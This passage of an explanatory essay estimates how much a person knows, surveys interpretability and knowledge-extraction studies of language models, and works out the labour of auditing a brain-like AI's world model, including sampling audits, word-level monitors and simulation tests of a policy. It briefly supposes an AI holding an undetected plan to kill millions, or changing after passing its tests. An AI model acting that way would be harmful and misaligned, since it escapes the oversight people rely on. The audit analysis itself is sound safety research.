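- 22 × 20,000 to 70,000 ≈ 440,000 to 1.5 million facts.

The sample is not typical of the concepts a person has, because most of its concepts are familiar objects, with parts, colours and uses that people can list. An idiom or the name of a distant town may bring very little to mind. A collection that Erin Buchanan and colleagues published in 2019 covers 4,436 concepts, not all of them objects, but that is less than a quarter of the lowest estimate of how many concepts a person has.

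People probably infer some of the properties they list. McRae and colleagues' 7,260 pairs contain only about 2,500 different properties, so the average property is listed for nearly three things. Someone who lists "has wings" for a robin, a sparrow and a crow may have stored it only once, for birds, and inferred it for each.

On the other hand, people leave out most of what they know. They tend to mention what makes a thing distinctive, so hardly anyone writes that a dog breathes or is smaller than a house. The cutoff also removes whatever only one or two people mention, including everything they learned from their own lives. The sixty facts about one pet in the earlier example are more than four times McRae and colleagues' average. People surely know less about most other things, but nobody has taken a random sample of a person's concepts and asked for facts about each one until the person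 ran out.

### Hand-built common sense

Computer scientists estimated the number of everyday facts because they wanted to give them to machines. In 1968 Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, thought that a machine would need about 100,000 elements of knowledge to behave sensibly in ordinary situations, and that a million, properly organised, would be enough for a very great intelligence. He told unconvinced readers to multiply the figures by ten.

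The longest attempt to write this knowledge down is Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984. His team wrote rules and facts in a logical language, such as that people stop buying things once they have died. The project's targets and totals grew together:

| Date | Forecast or total |
|---|---|
| 1986 | Lenat forecasts that a complete Cyc will need 250,000 rules |
| 1995 | About 1 million hand-written statements on 100,000 general concepts |
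| Recent years | Some 25 to 30 million statements |

The latest total is at least 100 times the forecast, yet Cyc's builders could never say that it contained everything an ordinary adult knows. This suggests that people tend to underestimate how much common sense there is. It doesn't show that an adult knows 30 million facts, because Cyc's later statements include specialist knowledge that no single person has, and some exist only to help the program reason. To store 30 million facts by the age of 50, a person would have to learn about 1,640 a day, or almost two a minute while awake.

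The 1995 version of Cyc may be the more useful comparison, because it consisted mostly of general knowledge written by hand. It had ten statements per concept. At that ratio, a person with 20,000 to 70,000 concepts would know 200,000 to 700,000 facts. That is close to the estimate from listed properties, although Cyc's builders were trying to leave out whatever the program could infer. The agreement is weaker than it looks, because the builders chose which concepts to include and when to stop describing each one.

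ConceptNet grew out of a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that invited the public to type in everyday facts. By 2004 some 14,000 people had contributed about 700,000 sentences, and a program had turned these into 1.6 million links between 300,000 concepts. Around 1.25 million of the links recorded only that two concepts were related in some way. The remaining 400,000 or so were more like facts, such as what something is used for or where people usually find it.

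The average contributor typed about 50 sentences, so the total depends more on how many people took part than on how much each of them knew. A version from 2017 had 21 million links, but many of them connected translations or synonyms in dozens of languages. Collections of facts extracted from language models are larger still, but they are evidence of what a program has learned rather than what a person knows.

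### Patterns that experts know

Lists of properties and collections of common-sense facts both miss most of what people learn in their work and hobbies. The most detailed estimates of this knowledge come from chess. *Biological evolution and human cognition are analogous information processing systems* (Castro-Alonso, Hidalgo and Sweller, 2024) describes the experiments behind these estimates. Players saw a position from a real game for five seconds, then tried to set up the pieces from memory. Masters did far better than weaker players. When William Chase and Herbert Simon used random positions, the masters lost their advantage, which suggested that they had been recognising familiar groups of pieces.

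Simon and Kevin Gilmartin estimated in 1973 how many of these groups, or chunks, a master knows. They wrote a program that stored patterns of pieces, recognised a few of them in a new position and recalled the pieces they contained. The program recalled more of the board when it had more patterns in memory. Simon and Gilmartin extended this relationship to the scores of human masters and concluded that a master needs between 10,000 and 100,000 patterns. Castro-Alonso and colleagues give the lower figure of about 10,000 for an expert. People often quote a midpoint of 50,000. A player who studied three hours a day for ten years would reach that number by learning between four and five patterns an hour.

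The estimate depends on when two patterns count as the same. The psychologist Dennis Holding objected that a group of pieces is still the same group if it moves one square to the left, and that a master might therefore need only about 2,500 patterns. Fernand Gobet and Simon tested the objection with mirror images of real positions. Players recalled these somewhat less well than the originals, so they seem to remember where on the board a pattern belongs. Gobet and Simon also found that masters recall even random positions slightly better than weaker players do, as expected if they know so many patterns that a few turn up by chance. Their later simulations used as many as 300,000 patterns.

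A chess pattern is closer to a concept than to a fact, since it lets a player treat different positions as alike. But masters also remember good moves for many patterns, and "in this kind of position, move the knight" is a fact. If a master knows one such fact per pattern, Simon and Gilmartin's estimate implies between 10,000 and 100,000 facts about chess positions. Few adults have studied anything as intensively as masters study chess, but many have spent far more than 10,000 hours at a job. A mechanic who knows what a particular rattle means has the same kind of knowledge. There seem to be no comparable counts for mechanics, so applying the chess figures to them is a guess.

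### Events from one's own life

People also know many facts about their own past. To estimate how well he remembered such facts, the Dutch psychologist Willem Wagenaar recorded about 2,400 events from his daily life over six years. For each event, he wrote down who was involved, what happened, where and when, and one further detail to check his memory. He later tested himself by revealing one piece of information at a time and trying to recall the others. Knowing what had happened helped him most, and the date was almost useless.

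After five years, he could not recall about 20 percent of the further details, even with all the reminders. That figure may overstate how much he had lost. He chose ten events that he seemed to have forgotten completely and asked other people who had been there about them. In every case, they told him something that brought the event back, although they may have only persuaded him that he remembered it.

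His diary covers 400 events a year. Someone who stored events at that rate from the age of 10 to 50, with five facts about each, would have taken in

400 × 40 × 5 = 80,000 facts.

Most people don't write down their days or study their notes, so perhaps only a quarter of these would survive, or 20,000.

The rate of 400 a year is Wagenaar's choice, however, because he recorded only one or two events a day. If a person instead stores five events a day and keeps 80 percent of the facts, the total is

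5 × 365 × 40 × 5 × 80% = 292,000 facts.

Stickgold and his colleagues tried to measure the rate more directly by hanging cameras around volunteers' necks. The cameras took a picture every 15 seconds, so that the researchers could compare what people had experienced with what they remembered. A 16-hour day would produce 3,840 pictures, which the researchers would still have to group into events. In Scientific American, Stickgold mentions 5 million discrete memories only as an example of a number that would be useful to know. Accumulating that many over 50 years would require about 274 lasting memories a day.

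As with pictures, people recognise far more than they can recall. When they are tested on events from their own diaries, with several reminders for each event, the amount they remember falls between the two.

### The encyclopedia comparison

Wolff (2016), in *Information Compression, Multiple Alignment, and the Representation and Processing of Knowledge*, used the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to estimate how much the average person knows. He assumed that people know about as many everyday things that are not in the encyclopedia as there are things in it that they don't know, which would mean that a person knows about as much as the encyclopedia contains. The encyclopedia fitted on two CDs, which hold about 1,300 megabytes, and Wolff estimated that its contents would take up around 4,000 megabytes without compression.

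Nothing supports the assumption that the two amounts are equal. A person might know ten times as much about everyday life as the encyclopedia contains, or a tenth as much. The size of the CDs is also a poor measure of how many facts they hold. *Britannica*'s roughly 40 million words take up about 240 megabytes at six characters a word, so most of the 4,000 megabytes must have been something other than text.

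The result is also implausibly high. It is about the same as Zheng and Meister's ceiling of 4 gigabytes for a lifetime of non-stop learning. At the earlier figure of 46 bits for a short fact, 4 gigabytes would be nearly 700 million facts, and a 50-year-old would have had to learn one every 1.5 seconds while awake.

### A range for stored facts

The calculation below combines the more useful of these estimates for a 50-year-old. It starts with general facts about concepts, then adds facts about people, events and a field of expertise.

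| Step | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Named concepts | 20,000 | 70,000 |
| Properties that people list for each | 14 | 22 |
| Allowance for what people know but don't list | × 1 | × 3 |
| Share stored, not inferred | 50% | 100% |
| General facts | 140,000 | 4,620,000 |
| Add facts about 550 people known personally | 20 each → 11,000 | 200 each → 110,000 |
| Add facts about events | 20,000 | 292,000 |
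| Add facts from one field of expertise | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Total | about 180,000 | about 5.1 million |

The figure of 550 people is how many the students in Jenkins and colleagues' study would have listed with unlimited time. The number of facts about each person, the allowance for unlisted knowledge and the share that is stored are all assumptions. The table leaves out concepts without a name, and some facts may appear in it twice, for example when an event involves a friend.

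Both totals are possible given how fast people learn. Over 50 years, the low one requires learning about 10 lasting facts a day and the high one about 280, or 17 to 18 per waking hour. At 46 bits each, the facts would take up 8 million to 236 million bits. Even the high figure is less than a quarter of Landauer's billion bits, which leaves room for faces, tunes and everything else people remember but can't state.

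The total depends most on how many facts a person is assumed to store about an ordinary concept, which is 7 in the low case and 66 in the high case. Using 66 in the low case raises its total from 180,000 to about 1.4 million, while using the high case's number of concepts instead raises it to only 530,000. Facts about people, events and expertise make up less than a quarter of the low total and about a tenth of the high one.

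If people infer half of the 66 facts when needed instead of storing them, the high total falls from 5.1 million to 2.8 million, though they would give the same answers to every question.

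## Listing what artificial neural networks have learned

An artificial neural network is easier to study than a brain because researchers can record every part of it and query it for days without a break. Most attempts to list a network's contents have used language models, which are trained on huge collections of writing to predict text. One project found about 12 million features in use in a single layer of a language model, and another extracted about 100 million statements. Both lists are incomplete, but their totals are far higher than the estimates for one person, which were 20,000 to 70,000 named concepts and 200,000 to 5 million stored facts.

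### Finding features

The individual units of a language model are hard to interpret, because most of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activity across many units that seem to have a single meaning. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the activity of the first as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

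activity ≈ baseline + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here d₁ is the first feature's pattern and f₁ is how active that feature is. Training penalises the autoencoder for reconstructing the activity badly and for using a lot of feature activity, so it learns to leave most features at zero.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized Anthropic model. They trained three dictionaries on activity from the model's middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each token (a word or part of a word), and together they accounted for at least 65 percent of the variation in the activity.

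| Features in the dictionary | Share that never became active in 10 million tokens | Features in use | Features for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 million | 1 |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 11 |

The number of features in use may be somewhat too low, since a feature for something that appears once in 20 million tokens could easily stay inactive in a sample of 10 million.

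Many features matched recognisable concepts. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. Another was active when the model read computer code that added numbers. When the researchers activated this feature while the model read code that multiplied 1 by 2, the model gave the answer 3 and described the code as addition. The feature therefore affected how the model worked.

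### How many known concepts had a feature

Templeton and colleagues tested how complete the dictionaries were by looking for features that matched particular concepts. They gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five features most active on the last token, and had the model describe what each one responded to. A person then judged whether any description singled out the concept.

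Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many areas. But the researchers found features for only about 60 percent of the boroughs, even in the largest dictionary.

Whether a concept had its own feature depended mostly on how often it appeared in text. The researchers tested 100 to 200 each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having a feature if it appeared slightly less often than once in N tokens, where N was the number of features in use. For the largest dictionary, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. By this rule, finding a feature for something that appears once in a billion tokens would take about a billion features.

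The rule suggests that features would greatly outnumber concepts even in a model of one person's knowledge. By the earlier estimate, a 20-year-old who learned only from conversation would have heard about 234 million words. A thing mentioned ten times would make up one word in 23 million. If the same rule held for a model trained on those conversations, its dictionary would need roughly 23 million features to have an even chance of including that thing. The conversations would contain only about 84,000 different strings of letters, so most of the features would represent something other than individual words.

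A model can represent a concept that has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large non-capital cities and one for places in New York state would together be enough to identify New York City. Someone who listed the model's concepts by inspecting each feature separately would miss New York City.

### One concept, many features

The San Francisco column in the table shows feature splitting, in which one feature in a small dictionary becomes several more specific ones in a larger dictionary. The model was the same each time, so the number of features for San Francisco depends on the dictionary as well as on what the model has learned. Biederman faced a similar choice between counting lamps once and counting 15 types of lamp.

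Larger dictionaries also add features for things the smaller ones don't cover. For example, the two larger dictionaries had a group of earthquake features near those for San Francisco, and the smallest had nothing similar there.

Features also overlap. The five features most active on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge" responded to the bridge itself, to words for "bridge" in several languages, to phrases with "Golden Gate", to the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and to famous landmarks. If each of a person's 20,000 to 70,000 named concepts split into 11 features, as San Francisco did, there would be 220,000 to 770,000 features. But San Francisco comes up often, and many rarer concepts may have no feature of their own.

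Features may not be the right units to count. Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of how many features the model contained, and doubted whether asking for a complete set was "even the right frame". They thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding them all. With their method, a full search of every layer would have taken more computing power than training the model.

They also thought that some knowledge might occupy a region with several dimensions instead of one direction per concept. They cited evidence that language models represent longitude and latitude, so someone inspecting a model might read a town's position from two directions, as on the mental maps that some philosophers propose.

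People may also look for the wrong features. Researchers studying a small network trained on the board game Othello first looked for features that showed whether a square held a black or a white piece. The network instead represented whether the piece belonged to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent. In another experiment that Templeton and colleagues cite, a sparse autoencoder found only 9 of 180 features describing the Othello board.

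Some features may partly reflect the text used to train the autoencoder. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) tested dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 on 10 million tokens from a different collection of text. In a dictionary of 131,000 features, 30 percent were active fewer than 200 times, compared with about 10 percent in a dictionary of 16,000. With text closer to the training data, the figure for the larger dictionary fell to 15 percent.

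### Labelling features automatically

Nobody can write millions of labels by hand, so Paulo and colleagues had language models do it:

1. They ran the model they were studying on a large amount of text and recorded where each feature was active.
2. They showed a second model 40 short passages in which the feature was active and asked it to describe what they had in common.
3. They gave the description to a scoring model, which had to predict where the feature would be active in other passages.

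Writing the labels cost about $200 per million features, and checking them cost much more. In one test, a scoring model judged whether a passage would activate the feature. In another, it judged whether the marked words in a passage were the ones that activated the feature. With the cheaper of two scoring models, the tests cost about $5,900 and $6,800 per million features, respectively. At those prices, labeling the 12 million features in use in the largest Claude dictionary would cost $2,400, and running the second test on all of them would cost about $81,000.

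The median scores for Gemma 2 were as follows:

| Label | Correct about passages | Correct about marked words |
|---|---|---|
| Taken from another feature at random | 51% | 51% |
| Written by a model for a single unit of the network | 59% | 62% |
| Written by a model for a feature | 74% | 76% |
| Written by a person for a feature | 74% | 75% |

A score of 76 percent, corrected for guessing as in the picture-memory experiments, means that the scorer knew about 52 percent of the answers. The labels written by people did no better, though they covered only 100 features. This suggests that many features are hard to describe in a sentence, or that better descriptions don't raise the score on this test.

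The test was also fairly easy. Most features are active in less than 0.1 percent of the text, so a random passage without the feature is usually unrelated to it. Paulo and colleagues cite work showing that many labels don't distinguish a feature from similar ones. A label such as "San Francisco" might score well for all 11 San Francisco features without describing how they differ.

Labels can also be too narrow. When a model was given only the passages in which one feature was most active, it described the feature as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. A wider sample showed that the feature also responded to "buff" and to the television character Buffy. The forum post *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* similarly argues that most of the time the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. If a label comes only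 from the strongest examples, an inspector may trust it too much.

Other features are easier to describe by the text they make the model write than by the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one that led a model to produce words about reputation, although the passages that activated it had no simple theme.

Newer methods try to make labels more precise. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaced free-form descriptions with a structured language. The resulting labels were about as accurate as ordinary ones but shorter and more consistent, and they helped people understand what features responded to. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) used an AI agent to propose competing explanations and write new prompts to test them. This gave better explanations than labelling a feature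 in one attempt, but the repeated testing takes more work per feature.

### Asking a model for everything it knows

Even a good label describes only what a feature responds to. For example, finding a feature for penguins does not show whether the model has learned that penguins cannot fly. Researchers who want a list of facts have therefore questioned the model directly.

Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for facts about the American engineer Vannevar Bush, written as three-part statements such as "Vannevar Bush – affiliation – MIT". They then asked about every named person, place, organisation or work in the answers, and repeated the process until they were ten steps from Bush. The resulting collection, GPTKB, took 27 hours to build and cost about a hundredth of a cent per correct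 statement, compared with an estimated $2 to $6 for earlier collections that people wrote by hand.

*GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used the stronger GPT-4.1 and took 18 days. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) added a step to determine whether two names refer to the same thing.

| | GPTKB | GPTKB v1.5 | GPTKB 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
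| Named things | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| True | 31% | 75.5% | 94.5% |
| False | 7% | 19.5% | 2% |
| Cost | $3,500 | $14,136 | about $7,000 |

A language model checked the first two versions of GPTKB by comparing 1,000 random statements with web search results. The 31 percent for the original GPTKB is low partly because another 61 percent of the statements were plausible but unconfirmed. For GPTKB 2.0, people checked 200 statements.

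False statements belong in the count, as they do for people. But a model can also produce a plausible statement that it would not repeat. To test this, Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini about Vannevar Bush 100 times. The largest group of similar answers contained 52 answers, with about 21 statements each and 79 different statements in total. On average, two answers shared about two-thirds of their statements, not counting paraphrases. The collection also included invented things, such as a series of fictional agents with ever higher numbers.

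The model's answers also depended on the direction of the question. Only about 8,000 of the 318,000 statements about spouses had a matching statement under the other spouse's name. People would normally treat the two statements as one fact, but someone inspecting a language model may need to check both.

### Why the statements don't add up to a total

A run that stops after ten steps leaves an unknown amount of the model's knowledge unlisted. Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, tested whether the questioning would ever finish on a narrow topic, such as ancient Babylon. With GPT-4.1-mini and questions in English, it finished every time, after about three hours and 11,700 statements. With two other models, it finished after about 5,700 and 4,100 statements. Llama 4 Scout had produced 2.5 million statements after four days and was still running,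 but many were invented or off topic. One was about Iraq's central bank, which opened long after the Babylonian empire ended.

The runs that finished were about the same size, but their contents differed. Two runs on Babylon shared only about a third of their names exactly, and about 58 percent of the names had a close match in meaning.

The wording of the questions also affects the total. In the original GPTKB, 860,000 things had ten statements and 66,000 had fifty. The round counts of ten and fifty probably reflect the instructions, which asked for more statements about better-known things.

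In *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026), the same model produced 63,900 statements about San Francisco in Spanish and 51,200 in English. Merging different names for the same thing cut the average number of statements about Babylon from 9,500 to 5,200, partly because the program did not query the model again about names it had merged. Only 78 percent of the merges the researchers checked were correct.

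Giordano and colleagues describe any such list as a lower bound on what a model has learned. They cite a proposal that developers publish a list with each model to help auditors. One list showed that GPT-6-Luna, a recent model, placed the wings of San Francisco's Transamerica Pyramid near its base instead of near the top. But the model may have other errors that the list doesn't include.

### Bits per parameter

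Parameters are the numbers that a network adjusts as it learns. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented facts so that they knew exactly how much there was to learn. The models stored up to about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even when each parameter was stored in only 8 bits. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits of knowledge, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain combined.

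In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random data, which have no patterns and can only be predicted by memorising them. As they added data, the amount memorised stopped rising at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 bits per parameter for small models that had to memorise random labels. The result therefore depends on the task and the model, although *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives 2 to 4 bits as the usual range.

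The billion bits that Landauer estimated for a lifetime's memory would fit into roughly 280 million to 1.3 billion parameters, at 0.78 to 3.6 bits per parameter. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, the hardware could hold only four times as much as the model had learned, while a person's synapses, at four to five bits each, could hold hundreds of thousands of times as much as Landauer's estimate. But the researchers deliberately filled their models, which nobody has done with a brain.

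The number of items an inspector would find in a network cannot be worked out from its capacity in bits alone. GPT-4o-mini has perhaps 8 billion parameters, though OpenAI has not published the number. Hu and colleagues calculated that this is 79 parameters for each statement they extracted. At 2 bits per parameter, that is 158 bits, more than three times the 46 bits in the earlier example of a short fact. The model could therefore hold many more facts than they extracted, or use the space for grammar, skills and everything else it has learned.

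### Many people's knowledge in one model

A language model learns from the writing of very many people, so its knowledge is broader than any one person's. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) counted 1.2 million people in GPTKB v1.5, while the students who took the face-recognition test could recognise about 5,000. Part of the difference between the 100 million statements and the estimate for one person therefore comes from how many people, films and villages appear in the model's training text. That part is weak evidence of how finely a mind divides up what it knows.

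The mix of knowledge also differs from a person's. In a sample of 1,000 things from GPTKB v1.5, 84 percent belonged to the humanities or the arts and 0.2 percent to science. The nationality was American in 31.5 percent of cases and Chinese in about 1 percent. Things with non-English names tended to link to one another, and fewer than a quarter of the paths that left English led back to it. Ghosh and colleagues took this as a sign that the model keeps much of its knowledge in separate clusters for each language. A person who speaks only one language would not have such clusters.

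GPTKB also leaves out much of what an ordinary person knows. The program generates further questions only about things with proper names, because early versions ended up collecting translations and word meanings. It would generate questions about the Golden Gate Bridge but not about bridges, and it would record "penguins cannot fly" only if that came up in an answer about something else. Features cover general concepts better, but many of them concern text itself, such as an item's position in a list or the punctuation of computer code.

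A language model also contains no facts about the reader's dog unless somebody has written about it. A model of one person's world would contain far fewer celebrities and far more private facts, along with faces, places and skills that the person has never put into words. There seems to be no published attempt to list the contents of such a model, so nobody knows how many features it would have for each human concept.

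## How much work an audit of a human-sized world model would take

Inspecting every word and expression in a human-sized world model would take one person about four years. Inspecting a brain's synapses one at a time would take millions of years, although it could be the same mind. The workload depends on what the inspectors count and how long they spend on each unit:

person-years = number of units × minutes per unit ÷ 120,000

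A person-year here is 2,000 hours of work, or 120,000 minutes. Ten inspectors could finish ten person-years of work in one year.

### From inventories to person-years

| What the inspectors check | Number of units | Time per unit | Total work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and expressions a 20-year-old recognises | 46,000 | 10 minutes | 3.8 person-years |
| Stored facts, low estimate | 200,000 | 1 minute | 1.7 person-years |
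| Stored facts, high estimate | 5 million | 1 minute | 42 person-years |
| All pairs among 40,000 concepts | 800 million | 1 minute | 6,700 person-years |
| Synapses | 100 trillion | 1 second | 14 million person-years |

An inspector who never slept or took a break would need 3.2 million years for the synapses.

The times per unit are assumptions. Ten minutes might be enough to read a label, look at some situations that activate the unit and decide whether anything is wrong. For a concept with ten facts, that allows a minute per fact. But in the high estimate of stored facts, an ordinary concept has 66, which would leave about nine seconds for each.

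Landauer's estimate of a billion bits implies a workload similar to the one based on counting facts. An inspector would need about 14 person-years to take in a billion bits at 10 bits per second, the rate Zheng and Meister estimate for human behaviour. This assumes that the contents are already in a form people can absorb at full speed, and it does not include time to check whether they are true.

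Checking concepts one at a time would miss errors in how they relate. A model could have accurate concepts of bleach and ammonia and still contain the false belief that they are safe to mix. A set of n concepts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or about 800 million for 40,000 concepts. Most of these pairs, such as penguins and mortgages, are not worth checking.

A more realistic audit would cover only the pairs that the model connects. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, imagines a world model with 10 million units and 1 billion connections, or 100 connections per unit. At that ratio, 40,000 concepts would have 4 million connections, and checking each for one minute would take 33 person-years. But this audit would miss dangerous combinations that the model has not stored and would work out only when somebody asked.

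The choice of unit affects the workload far more than the size of the mind does. In the vocabulary test by Brysbaert and colleagues, 20-year-olds at the 95th percentile knew 1.9 times as many lemmas as those at the 5th. At ten minutes per lemma, an audit would take 4.3 person-years at the 95th percentile and 2.3 at the 5th. Switching from words to pairs of concepts multiplies the work by more than 1,700.

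### When ten minutes is not enough

The calculation for words assumes that each unit comes with a label. In a learned world model, an inspector would instead find unlabelled connections like Byrnes's example, in which node 1984357 implies node 9238572 with a strength of 0.16209. This might mean that a certain brand of tyre often goes with a certain style of hubcap, but the inspector would have to work that out. If working out what a unit means took an eight-hour day, 46,000 units would take 184 person-years instead of 3.8.

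The units may also not match human concepts. If every word or expression corresponded to 11 units, as San Francisco did in the largest Claude dictionary, there would be 506,000 units, and auditing them at ten minutes each would take 42 person-years. Having more units is the easier problem, because people might still recognise what each one means. Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to also invent its own concepts. An inspector might need weeks to learn such a concept before judging whether it was dangerous, as a student does with an unfamiliar idea in physics.

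A label may be correct only in some situations. Thane Ruthenis, in *Research Agenda* (2025), a proposal for building world models that people can read, gives the example of a cell in the eye, which responds to different objects depending on where a person looks. If the cell were labelled "apple" after one test, the label would be wrong once the person looked elsewhere. Checking every unit in five different situations would raise the estimate from 3.8 person-years to 19, and might still miss a rare second meaning.

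The calculation also treats the model as fixed, although a person keeps learning. Byrnes suggests that people consult their world model perhaps five times a second and edit it just as often. That makes 105 million edits in a year of 16-hour days. Checking each edit for a minute would take about 880 person-years for every year the mind was in use.

Most of those edits presumably have little lasting effect. By the earlier estimate, a 50-year-old has stored an average of 10 to 280 lasting facts per day of life. Checking 280 facts at a minute each would take less than five hours, so one full-time inspector could keep up with one person's learning. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to run at 10 to 100 times human speed. If a machine stored facts at 100 times the high human rate, checking them would take about 85 full-time inspectors.

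Checking only new facts would also miss changes in old ones. Someone who learns that a friend has been lying for years may reinterpret hundreds of earlier conversations. The lie is one new fact, but an inspector would have to recheck much of what the person believes about the friend.

### Checking a random sample

Inspectors could save most of this work by checking a random sample, much as vocabulary researchers test people on a sample of words. Suppose a share p of the units is faulty, meaning that they are wrong or dangerous. The chance that n randomly chosen units all pass is

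(1 − p)ⁿ.

If 0.0998 percent of all units were faulty, a random sample of 3,000 would have a 5 percent chance of containing no faulty units. So if all 3,000 pass, inspectors can say with 95 percent confidence that no more than about 0.1 percent of all units are faulty. At ten minutes per unit, the work would take one person 500 hours, or about three months.

However, 0.1 percent of 46,000 units is 46, so the model could still have a false belief about bleach, another about a common medicine and 44 more faults. If only one unit were faulty, inspectors would have to check 43,700 units, or 95 percent of the list, to have a 95 percent chance of finding it.

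A sample of 3,000 gives the same limit on the faulty share, 0.1%, however long the list is, but the number of faults that could remain grows with the list. That limit allows up to 5,000 faults among 5 million facts and up to 800,000 among 800 million pairs of concepts.

An audit of a model of a real person's knowledge would probably find faults, because everybody has some false beliefs. If 30 of the 3,000 inspected units failed, inspectors would estimate that about 1 percent of all 46,000 units, or 460, were faulty, with a likely range of roughly 300 to 600. They would know that the model needed work but would have found only 30 of the faults.

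These figures also hold only if inspectors recognise every fault in the sample. If they missed half, a clean sample of 3,000 would be compatible with 92 faulty units instead of 46. A larger sample would not correct for this unless the inspectors knew how often they missed faults.

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, objects that nobody can reliably predict a neural network's performance in unlimited uses from a limited number of tests. He proposes instead enclosing the network in a "guardrail" that is provably safe whatever the network does. His objection is strongest against tests of behaviour, because nobody has a list of all future situations from which to draw a random sample. Inspectors can, however, draw a random sample from a finite list of units, even without a theory of how the network works. Finding no faults in that sample would only partly answer Worden, because it would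 not show what the model will do when it combines the units in a new situation.

### Searching for the concepts that matter

A random sample gives a mistaken belief about a medieval battle the same weight as one about poison. Inspectors who care mainly about danger could start with the concepts most likely to cause harm, such as explosives, deadly viruses and the model's own off switch. Spending a full working day on each of 200 such concepts would take 0.8 person-years.

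The auditors could then check how these 200 concepts relate to others. Checking the 19,900 pairs among the 200 would take 1.7 person-years at ten minutes each. Pairing each of the 200 with all 40,000 concepts gives about 8 million pairs, which would take 67 person-years at a minute each. That is 1 percent of the work of checking every possible pair, and it would include the pair of bleach and ammonia if either was among the 200.

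To find a concept, inspectors could show the model text or pictures about it and record which units become active. This avoids labelling everything else, but it may not work for concepts that have no unit of their own, as with many of the London boroughs in the Claude study. Inspectors also have to think of a concept before they can look for it, so they would not search for a danger that nobody had imagined.

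A random sample can help show whether the inspectors' list of dangerous concepts is incomplete. Suppose they search for the 200 concepts on their list and then check 3,000 other units at random. If three of these are dangerous, a model of 46,000 units probably contains about 46 such units, and the list was too short. If none are, the inspectors have some evidence that they thought of most dangers, but they could still have missed the worst one.

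### Byrnes and Forch on brain-like AI

Researchers disagree about whether people could audit a world model that a machine learned for itself. In an online exchange, Valentin Forch accepted that a brain-like world model would not be an open book but thought it should be easier to understand than other designs. Byrnes replied that "not an open book" was an understatement. "It's a massive unlabeled data structure," he wrote, and understanding it would be "a huge research project" at best. Because the model would keep learning, he argued, its developers would have to keep pausing it to repeat the project, while a competitor could be running 100,000 copies at full speed.

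Forch argued that only a few high-level states, far fewer than 100, would be active in the model at any time, since a person can imagine only a few things at once. He said inspectors could pick out these states because they would stay the same when the input changed slightly, as the concept of a dog does when the dog turns its head. He expected this to be easier than Anthropic's current work on language models.

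Byrnes's example had a few thousand units active in a single plan. If inspectors already had labels and needed ten seconds per unit, reading 100 units would take 17 minutes and reading 3,000 would take more than eight hours. Both would be too slow to follow a mind that has several thoughts a second. The full inventory can still be large when few units are active at a time, as it was in Claude, which used millions of features.

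Forch proposed testing a system's policy, the part that chooses actions, in simulation rather than having people read every thought. Developers would separate the policy from the world model, then use the world model to simulate what would happen if the policy were in charge. They could discard the policy if, for example, many people died in the simulation. A policy that passed could then run at full speed. Forch accepted that the test might take a while, but thought it would be insane to skip it.

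This would save a great deal of work, because inspectors would need to recognise only a few important outcomes instead of understanding every unit. They would still have to find where the model represents an outcome such as "many people died". Byrnes asked what procedure would reveal that a list of several thousand unlabelled units was a plan to kill 200 million people. Forch answered that developers would have to work out what the states meant, and that this would be manageable because so few would be active at once.

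Even if that worked, a policy that passed the test could change as it learned more. Forch's plan is therefore more convincing for a system that stops learning before people use it. He also expects a brain-like world model to be compact and close to human concepts, but this is untested because nobody has built one.

Byrnes has suggested a partial solution in which developers could train about 30,000 small monitors, one for every word in a dictionary, to report whether a thought relates to that word. The monitors would learn from examples labelled by people, so nobody would have to interpret the model's units one by one. But he worries that they would give only a limited, unclear and distorted view of the model. There would also be no monitor for a concept the machine had invented.

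He has also considered matching the learned model to a readable one such as Cyc, a hand-written collection of common-sense knowledge. He hopes for a fuzzy match at best, with gaps on both sides. But he sees some promise in the fact that computers can learn to translate between languages without example translations. If two structures match closely enough, their parts probably describe the same things.

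### Models built to be readable

Ruthenis wants developers to avoid the labelling problem by using a process that would compress large amounts of data into a world model written in a symbolic language. Understanding this model would be like learning "a vast complex codebase" and new physics from a textbook at the same time. That would be hard, but people know how to learn both.

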